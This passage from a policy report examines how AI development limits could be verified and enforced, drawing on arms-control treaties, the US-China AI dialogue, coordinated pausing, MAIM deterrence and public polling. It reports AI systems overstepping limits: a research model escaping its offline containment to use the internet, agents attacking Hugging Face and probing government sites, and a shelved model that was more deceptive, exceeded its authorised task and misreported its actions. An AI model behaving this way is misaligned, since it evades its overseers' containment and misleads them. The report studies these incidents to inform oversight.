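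| **Montreal Protocol** | About 20 staff; no inspectors | Countries' reports that they had phased out nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals | Illegal production in China, which outside scientists detected |

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked towards a bomb in other buildings at the same site. The agency's board has formally found six countries in breach of their agreements, but the agency's own measurements gave the first strong evidence only in North Korea's case. Romania and Libya confessed, and the other three were exposed by a war (Iraq), an exile group (Iran) and an Israeli air strike (Syria).

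The IAEA's failure in Iraq shows that inspectors need access to places the host has not declared. In 1997 the agency began offering countries an additional agreement that allows this, usually at 24 hours' notice, and about 140 have brought it into force. AI inspectors would benefit less from such visits, because an owner can wipe a computer before they arrive, while uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up years later.

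Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have an even stronger right on paper. Any of them can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet in almost 30 years no member is known to have requested one, even against Syria, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation and finding nothing would humiliate the accuser. An AI agreement should therefore require intrusive inspections at some randomly chosen sites, so that no member has to accuse another. AI inspections would also be harder than chemical ones because governments would have to keep revising their definition of a dangerous model, whereas a nerve agent's molecular structure doesn't change.

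The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

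AI companies would make the same objection, so negotiators should settle how inspectors will protect secrets before they agree on a ban. AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because a frontier training run still needs a very large number of chips, while a small laboratory can grow anthrax.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, and the two countries inspected each other without any international agency. Inspectors arriving at a missile base received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each. They picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could keep covered. The hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so making the list accurate for only one would not have been enough. Under an earlier treaty, up to 30 American inspectors had lived beside a Soviet missile factory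 at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched what came out of its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Rivals can therefore accept each other's inspectors, even for long periods, if both sides get the same access. But the missiles belonged to the governments that signed the treaties. For AI, the US government would have to open private companies' buildings, and it would need a new law or the companies' consent to do so.

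The Montreal Protocol relied on incentives. It barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with outsiders, and rich countries have paid more than $4 billion to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every country in the UN joined. The treaty depends on governments' own reports, but scientists can independently measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been about 25% higher since 2012 than before. Other scientists later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and global emissions soon fell.

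A treaty on AI should likewise allow outsiders to gather evidence that no government controls. They will have less evidence to find, since secret training leaves no chemical in the atmosphere. Satellite images are the nearest substitute, but they can't show what a site's chips are computing.

### Who would send the inspectors

An AI inspectorate would not have to be very large. Scher and Thiergart put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500. Visiting each one four times a year would take about 190 inspectors, if they averaged about 11 visits each, as IAEA inspectors do. Permanent teams of 30, as at Votkinsk, would take 600 people for the 20 largest sites. Recruiting either number could be difficult, because AI companies can pay the same specialists much more than a public agency can.

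The United States and China could start with mutual inspections, which would be quicker to arrange than a new agency. New START took about a year to negotiate, though its negotiators could reuse much of an earlier treaty, and inspections began two months after it took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created a new agency, took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force.

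Mutual inspections are also fragile. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume after it invaded Ukraine. When the treaty expired in February 2026, there was no agency to continue the inspections. An agency can survive a dispute between two of its members, although a host country can still shut out the agency's inspectors.

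As a reasonable compromise, the United States and China could inspect each other while a third country acceptable to both runs the neutral computer cluster and keeps the records. Singapore is one candidate, since it has close ties to both. Other countries could join later through a certification scheme like the one Trager and colleagues describe. Many would resent being excluded from the first negotiations, but waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree would leave frontier developers without any checks for several more years.

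### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China are a long way from mutual inspections. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

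The two governments published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that according to the White House the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. These differences are trivial in themselves, but they show that the two sides have not yet had to agree on a single document, as they would for a treaty.

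Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The United States and the Soviet Union began to solve this problem in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. In 1988 they opened permanently staffed centres that exchange messages in fixed formats. Under New START, the American and Russian centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years, or nearly six a day, almost all of them routine.

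A channel that governments save for emergencies may fail when they need it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routine use keeps a channel working and lets its staff get to know one another, so the AI channel could also carry regular messages, such as the dates of large security tests or notice of a newly discovered flaw that agents could exploit.

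The two governments would also need a list of events they must report to each other. It might include AI agents from one country attacking computers in the other, the theft of a frontier model's weights, and a model running outside its developer's control. July's attack on Hugging Face would have qualified if the victim had been Chinese, but reporting it through the channel would have helped little, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its role a day after working it out.

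A government might not believe even a quick warning from another. Suppose AI agents running on American servers disrupt Chinese hospitals, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. Beijing would have to consider whether the attack was deliberate and the call just an excuse. The warning would be more convincing if it included the servers' addresses and a way to block them, which would help the hospitals whatever the motive. An outside investigator could later check the logs, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

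### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

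According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account does not mention an agreement on military AI, new rules for testing models or any progress on the incident channel.

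Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major" military actions and operations. A rule for major operations could still let a drone choose its own targets once a human had ordered the attack. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the new agreement would go further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the other could check compliance, and armed forces are among the least likely organisations to admit inspectors.

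It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. It was still due on 17 November, and neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI during trade talks before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The trade talks are easier to follow. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of a new Board of Trade, gave its date and named the working group that would meet next. The AI dialogue needs at least that much structure before it can produce a test that both countries use.

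### The institutes' network and the UN panel

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their first joint exercise, several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Rival states should solve such problems before a disputed result can cause a crisis. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

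The network has the right skills for setting standards, but it can't compel anyone to follow them, and China was not a founding member. Several Chinese research institutions formed their own counterpart in 2025. Inviting that group to a joint test of an open-weight model would be an easy first step, since anyone can download the model and nobody would have to reveal a secret. The members could leave out tests for biological weapons, because those tests might teach participants something dangerous.

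The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much broader membership. It has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, and its job is to summarise the evidence each year, on non-military AI only, without recommending policies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can give countries without their own institutes a trusted account of the risks, but it has no right to see unreleased models, so it will know little more about them than other outsiders do.

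### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

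These guardrails would cover much of what outsiders can't see, but they wouldn't limit how fast developers may advance. The announcement also leaves open who the experts would be and what would happen to a developer that refused to admit them. Some answers may come in the details of new international standards, which the AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

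The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. The institutes began without China, and the United States voted against the UN panel. The G20 endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019, but it decides by consensus and has no permanent staff, so it is better at endorsing principles than at checking whether countries follow them. The Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created at their 2009 London summit to coordinate national financial regulators, is a more useful precedent. A similarly small board for AI could compare countries' rules and publish which ones fell short, much as Trager and colleagues suggest.

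The compact would also have to fit with the statement on national sovereignty that G20 ministers issued in September. The guardrail on independent checks is the most likely to conflict with it, since some governments would see foreign experts inside their companies as interference. Britain could avoid most of the objections by letting each country appoint its own experts and having other members review their methods. Governments might accept that version, but a rival would have less reason to believe the results.

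### What the different governments want

The United States is willing to talk to China but resists global rules. Trump said at the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent considers America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This position is compatible with a hotline and perhaps with shared tests, but hardly with an agency that could declare an American company in breach of the rules.

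China wants both direct talks with the United States and a larger role for international organisations. It has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. American officials may suspect that China favours coordination because it is behind in AI. The United States could test this by proposing a measure that would burden both sides equally, such as inspecting one data centre in each country.

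Britain has a respected testing institute, the AI Security Institute, but its only frontier AI company, Google DeepMind, is American-owned. It therefore has more to gain from common standards than from a race, and it has offered the institute's help to other countries. This help could provide some of the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues had in mind. Some governments would not accept the institute as neutral, because Britain is a close ally of the United States and the institute relies on cooperation from American companies.

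Most countries have no frontier developer and little say in international AI governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. AI accidents could still harm these countries, and many also want affordable access to the technology. Trager and colleagues would give them seats on the board of the organisation they propose, and would have that organisation or a separate body share safe AI with them.

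Some of these countries also have something to bargain with. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, and Malaysia hosts data centres that foreign companies rent. An agreement between only the United States and China would leave gaps in such places. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for inspections there and give the host countries access to computing power in return for allowing them.

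## Responding when a limit is crossed

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had understated its plutonium. They were right, but none of the governments' responses lasted, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors can only report a breach, so even excellent ones give nobody a reason to comply unless someone else penalizes it.

The middle of a crisis is a bad time to design a response. The developer has already spent a fortune on the model, its rivals would like to see it held back, and the evidence is usually incomplete. The parties should therefore settle five things in advance:

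- the trigger, which is the measured result or event that sets off the response
- who confirms that the trigger has occurred
- which developers must then stop
- which activities they must stop, and which can continue
- what they must show before they restart

The choice of which activities to stop matters because a company that pauses training can still let its staff use a finished model to design the next one, and a company that cancels a release can continue training.

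Companies' safety policies already cover some of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these policies. But each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it.

### A pause that spreads from one developer to the rest

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one developer's bad test result should stop work at the others too. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

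1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
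4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outside body overseeing the work.
5. Developers restart once they reach an agreed level of safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the level that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority.

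| | Voluntary | Agreement between developers | Shared auditor | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
| **Who tells the others** | The developer, by publishing its results | The developer | The auditor | The regulator |
| **Who enforces the pause** | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The auditor | The regulator, with fines |
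| **Who permits a restart** | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor the best compromise between what would be good for society and what might actually happen, though they eventually want a legal requirement. In 2023 they thought only METR, then called ARC Evals, could do the job. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the role less hypothetical. But neither company has publicly agreed to stop work if METR tells it to, or to let METR alert the other.

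Alaga and Schuett don't say how badly a model must do to fail under their scheme, or how alike two models must be to count as "similar". They mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria for similarity, but developers keep most of these secret from one another. A company that hears about a rival's failure may not know whether it has to stop. An auditor with access to both models could tell the company.

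A developer could also train a model to pass the tests without making it safe, which is a reason to keep some tests secret. It could submit one version for testing and release another. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the one OpenAI released. A company may also want to trigger a pause because it would hurt competitors, whether the company is trying to catch up or to protect its lead. Publishing how the tests work and protecting whistleblowers would make it riskier to cheat on the tests or trigger a pause for competitive advantage.

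Limiting progress during a pause is difficult because some methods for making a model safer also make it more capable, so developers can keep competing on capability through safety work. If they may also keep improving their algorithms on small models, they could combine those improvements with full computing power when the pause ends, and capability would jump. A pause that stops only large training runs therefore delays some progress without preventing it.

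Enforcement is weak in every version except the legal one. A company might break its contract and pay the penalty if the paused model were worth billions. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and having cloud providers cut off computing power to a company that ignores a pause.

Competition law is also a bigger obstacle than they hoped. They thought separate contracts with a third party would probably avoid the problem, but stressed that they were not antitrust experts. If every developer signs the same contract because it knows its rivals are signing too, a court could still treat the contracts as one agreement to restrict supply.

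Alaga and Schuett admit they had no empirical evidence for the benefits. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is encouraging, but when such a case arises, people could easily disagree about whether the capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the model it shelved

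OpenAI's conduct in 2026 came closest to testing these ideas, though it reached only the second step. The company paused some of its work twice and dropped one planned release.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline got onto the internet during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

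| | August pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | July's attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might have "Critical" cyber capability | A research model reached the internet | The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, of staying within its authorised task and of reporting what it had done |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | A release planned for October |
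| **Condition for restarting** | For the largest run, more evidence that the safeguards worked and the model behaved as intended | Proof that OpenAI had closed the gap, and further attempts to break the safeguards | None published |
| **What rivals did** | Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, but no joint pause followed | Anthropic continued to prepare Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic took the capability record in November |
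| **What outsiders could confirm** | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | That the model did not go on sale |

OpenAI made all three decisions itself. Under its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends a decision, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process, with no vote for outsiders. The framework makes an exception for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model first, and Fortune (2025) reported that this exception could extend even to "critical risk". OpenAI could therefore loosen its limit because a rival was reckless.

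September's trigger was the clearest of the three. OpenAI had written a safety case for the training run, a structured argument, with evidence, that the work was safe enough to go ahead. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Once that assumption proved false, the argument for continuing failed, and nobody had to agree on how dangerous the model was. Other developers could use similar triggers by listing the assumptions their safety cases depend on and agreeing to stop if one fails.

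The same incident showed that a good alarm is not enough to stop a run. In August OpenAI had set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the work. TechSpot reports that in September the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

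OpenAI has since improved its shutdown systems, which can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order and also halt it if the control system breaks down, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order, which is usually much longer.

Outsiders had very little information. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days, meeting the target of six business days it had set earlier that month for straightforward cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes that policy, which is voluntary because the industry has no common standard. The oldest of the six incidents had happened the previous October. If it had been meant to trigger a response from other developers, they would have learned of it about 11 months late.

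The length of the September pause is uncertain. OpenAI later gave the dates as 20 September to 1 October, but in its own report the company said that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider decision to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted as little as six days. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to the company. News of the restart came about three weeks after it happened, in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

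A pause is also hard to detect from outside because developers can use the chips for other work. Alaga and Schuett sensibly advise developers to plan that work in advance, but satellite images and electricity readings would then show a busy data centre. A rival would need evaluators inside the company to confirm that anything had stopped.

OpenAI's rivals had little reason to follow when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. On 23 September, METR was already recording its observations of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5.2. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI itself released two smaller GPT-6 models that week. Six days later, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House accord, which does not specify what the others should do when one of them stops. Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

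Stopping every developer because of a fault in OpenAI's network would have been excessive. A more proportionate rule would require the other developers to check for the same weakness within a few days, report the result to a shared auditor, and pause only if they found it. A finding about the model itself, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions, is more likely to apply to other developers' models, because developers train their models in similar ways.

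The shelved release is the most reassuring of the three cases because a company gave up a product it could have sold. The decision doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and joined Anthropic's latest model at the top of Epoch's index. But while customers can see that a model hasn't been released, they can't see whether the developer's staff still use it.

OpenAI seems willing to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An outside evaluator who could read those documents and object before a restart would supply the independent judgement that was missing in 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised proposals for combining joint action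 by developers with government intervention.

### What states can do about a breach

Governments need several responses of varying severity. If the only penalty is to end the agreement, the other side will probably overlook small breaches, because it would rather keep a slightly broken agreement than have none. A party that understands this can break the rules a little at a time.

Consultation is the mildest response. It requires almost no resources and protects honest parties from an inspector's mistakes, but it can go on for years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence. The Soviet Union denied the breach until 1989 and then dismantled the radar. An AI agreement should give the accused side a fixed time to explain, perhaps two weeks, before the next response begins.

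A government can then publish its evidence. This can embarrass a company or worry its investors, but it has less effect on a determined state. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that a treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed five years later. Publicity works best with evidence, such as commercial satellite images, that others can check and that exposes no secret source.

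Cutting off markets or chips is much more painful, but it works slowly because the country keeps the chips it already has. If its computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, then after a year of embargo it would have 40% (1 / 2.5) of what it would have had without one. After a month, it would still have about 93%. The threat is weaker still against China, which already can't buy the best American chips.

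The speed of the decision matters as much as the severity of the penalty. An exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a faster response. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, so no single country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. An AI agreement could similarly stop chip sales automatically after a confirmed breach, unless the members voted to continue them.

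### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project. The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang (2025). They argue that any great power would damage a rival's project rather than let it produce an AI that could dominate everybody else. If each side expects this, neither can gain much by racing for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think the great powers are more or less in it already. The possible actions range from spying, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres.

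The sabotage threatened under MAIM has one advantage over sanctions. It reduces what a party gains by cheating instead of adding to what it loses. It could therefore still deter a breach that is worth more to that party than the whole agreement, for instance when the party thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

For the threat to work, each side must be able to detect a dangerous project in time, disrupt it, and disrupt it again after repairs. Each must believe that the other would act. Both need a similar idea of what would provoke an attack. The victim must treat the damage as a limited response to its AI project and not as the start of a war.

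The last condition is the most worrying. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first at something that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. A nuclear power that lost a large data centre might retaliate against targets other than computers. It might also blame the wrong culprit. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents were behind July's attack on Hugging Face, and a similarly unsure government could mistake the actions of escaped agents for foreign sabotage, or the reverse.

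Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that escalation is a danger. They want governments to make the possible steps clear in advance, so that nobody misreads a limited act, and to build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway and that a deliberate system of deterrence could make the situation more stable. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the alternative is peace, but it is less convincing if the alternative is an agreement with inspections, which would give each side a way to deal with its fears before it considered an attack.

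The other main objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argued that deterrence needs clearer lines than the original proposal gave. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns especially about AI research that runs by itself, but companies are approaching that gradually. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, by the company's own measure. A rival would have to decide whether to act at 50%, 90% or only at 100%, and it could not measure the figure from outside. It might attack a harmless project if it acted early, or be too late if it waited for certainty.

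Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce this uncertainty through espionage, greater openness and inspections in which AI systems protect each side's secrets. But the threat of sabotage makes such openness harder to get, because a government that declares its data centres to inspectors also gives a potential attacker a list of targets. Sabotage will probably remain a threat whatever a treaty says, but negotiators should keep it out of the agreed penalties and promise not to use declarations to choose targets.

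### How much delay a limit can tolerate

A violator keeps working until someone stops it. Scores on Epoch's capability index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so six months of concealed work at that pace would add about 7 points. That is more than the margin of the November 2026 record, which beat the previous one by 5 points.

A limit therefore has to sit some way below the level that the parties actually fear. The gap they need is

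margin = pace × (time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose that inspectors need four months to notice a secret project and two weeks to confirm it, and that governments then take six weeks to act. At 14 points a year, the six-month total comes to 7 points, of which detection accounts for 4.7, confirmation for 0.6 and the decision for about 1.8. Halving the time to detection would save 2.3 points, while a faster off switch would save almost nothing. But a slow decision can easily become the largest part. Iran's case took more than four years from exposure to sanctions, which would add about 60 points at the same rate, compared with 1.2 for the 30-day procedure.

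The parties need a larger margin to allow for measurement error. If a score has a standard error of 2 points, as in the earlier example of a speed limit, a model's true capability could be about 4 points higher than its score. Suppose the parties want no model to reach 190, an invented danger level. The table shows where they would have to set the trigger if the whole response took six months, and how long a delay a fixed margin of 7 points would cover, leaving measurement error aside.

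| Pace, in points a year | Gain during a six-month delay | Trigger needed to stay below 190 | Longest delay that a 7-point margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 179 | 6 months |
| 21 | 10.5 | 175.5 | 4 months |
| 28 | 14 | 172 | 3 months |
| 42 | 21 | 165 | 2 months |

If progress were 14 points a year, the trigger would be 179, which is 5 points above November's record of 174, so developers could continue for about four months before reaching it. At 28 points a year, the trigger would be 172, which is below the record, so they would have to stop on the day the agreement began. The faster pace is plausible, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

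Progress may also speed up during the concealed work, especially if AI is doing the research. If the pace rose steadily from 14 to 28 points a year over the six months, the hidden gain would be about 10 points instead of 7. The parties would therefore need to base the margin on the fastest progress they think plausible and review it every few months. Otherwise, they would have to speed up their inspections and decisions to keep pace with the developers' research.

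## Giving the public a check on developers and governments

A developer or government that breaks a limit may go unpunished if the people who could penalize it don't want to. Citizens can pressure developers and governments with tools that vary greatly in force and speed.

| What citizens can do | What it can compel | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote for a legislature** | Laws, hearings and demands for documents, if the winners choose to use them | Elections every two years in the US, then months or years for a law |
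| **Refuse a data centre** | A company has to build somewhere else | Months |
| **Sue, or persuade an official to sue** | Documents, payments and changes to how a company works | Weeks for an emergency order, years for a final judgment |
| **Deliberate in an assembly** | Nothing, unless a government has promised to act on the result | Several months to a year |
| **Publish ratings of companies** | Nothing | Weeks, and as often as the raters like |

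### How many people want AI to slow down

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by phone from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

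People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a cap or a pause, and their reasons differ. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A law requiring a human driver might fully satisfy him without slowing any training runs. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, so the fear of falling behind China seems to matter less to voters than to politicians.

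Pollsters in other countries have asked different questions, which makes comparison difficult. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States. Pew did not include China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online samples in China tend to be more urban and educated than the population.

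The closest Chinese polling on the pace of AI development is a small online survey from 2023 by Zeng Yi and colleagues in Beijing. Over 90% of the 566 respondents wanted every large model to follow an ethics and safety framework, but fewer than a third supported a six-month pause on the largest experiments. Chinese leaders therefore probably face less public pressure to slow down, and Chinese citizens can't vote them out. American voters could restrain American developers while nobody restrains Chinese ones, which is another reason to want an agreement that binds both countries.

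### What voters decided in November 2026

Americans worried about AI had no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, but the AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so the result is not a mandate for pacing.

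It could still produce a useful check fairly soon. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Congressional committees can use both from January 2027 without the president's agreement. A law limiting AI development would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so it might have to wait until 2029.

Local votes on data centres were much more one-sided. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These are good reasons to reject a building, but the votes are weak evidence of support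 for slowing AI, because people who vote against a local data centre may not mind the same chips running elsewhere. A better test would be whether people still objected after the company had paid for its own power and water.

Enough refusals could slow AI anyway by making compute scarcer, though not by very much. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, then losing a tenth of it sets the total back by only about six weeks:

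ln(1 / 0.9) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.115 years

Refusals could also make AI harder to monitor, if developers respond by building many small sites or moving abroad. Towns might do more good by bargaining. For example, a county could grant permission only if the owner agrees to publish the site's electricity use every month, which would help outsiders estimate how many chips it holds.

### California's case against OpenAI

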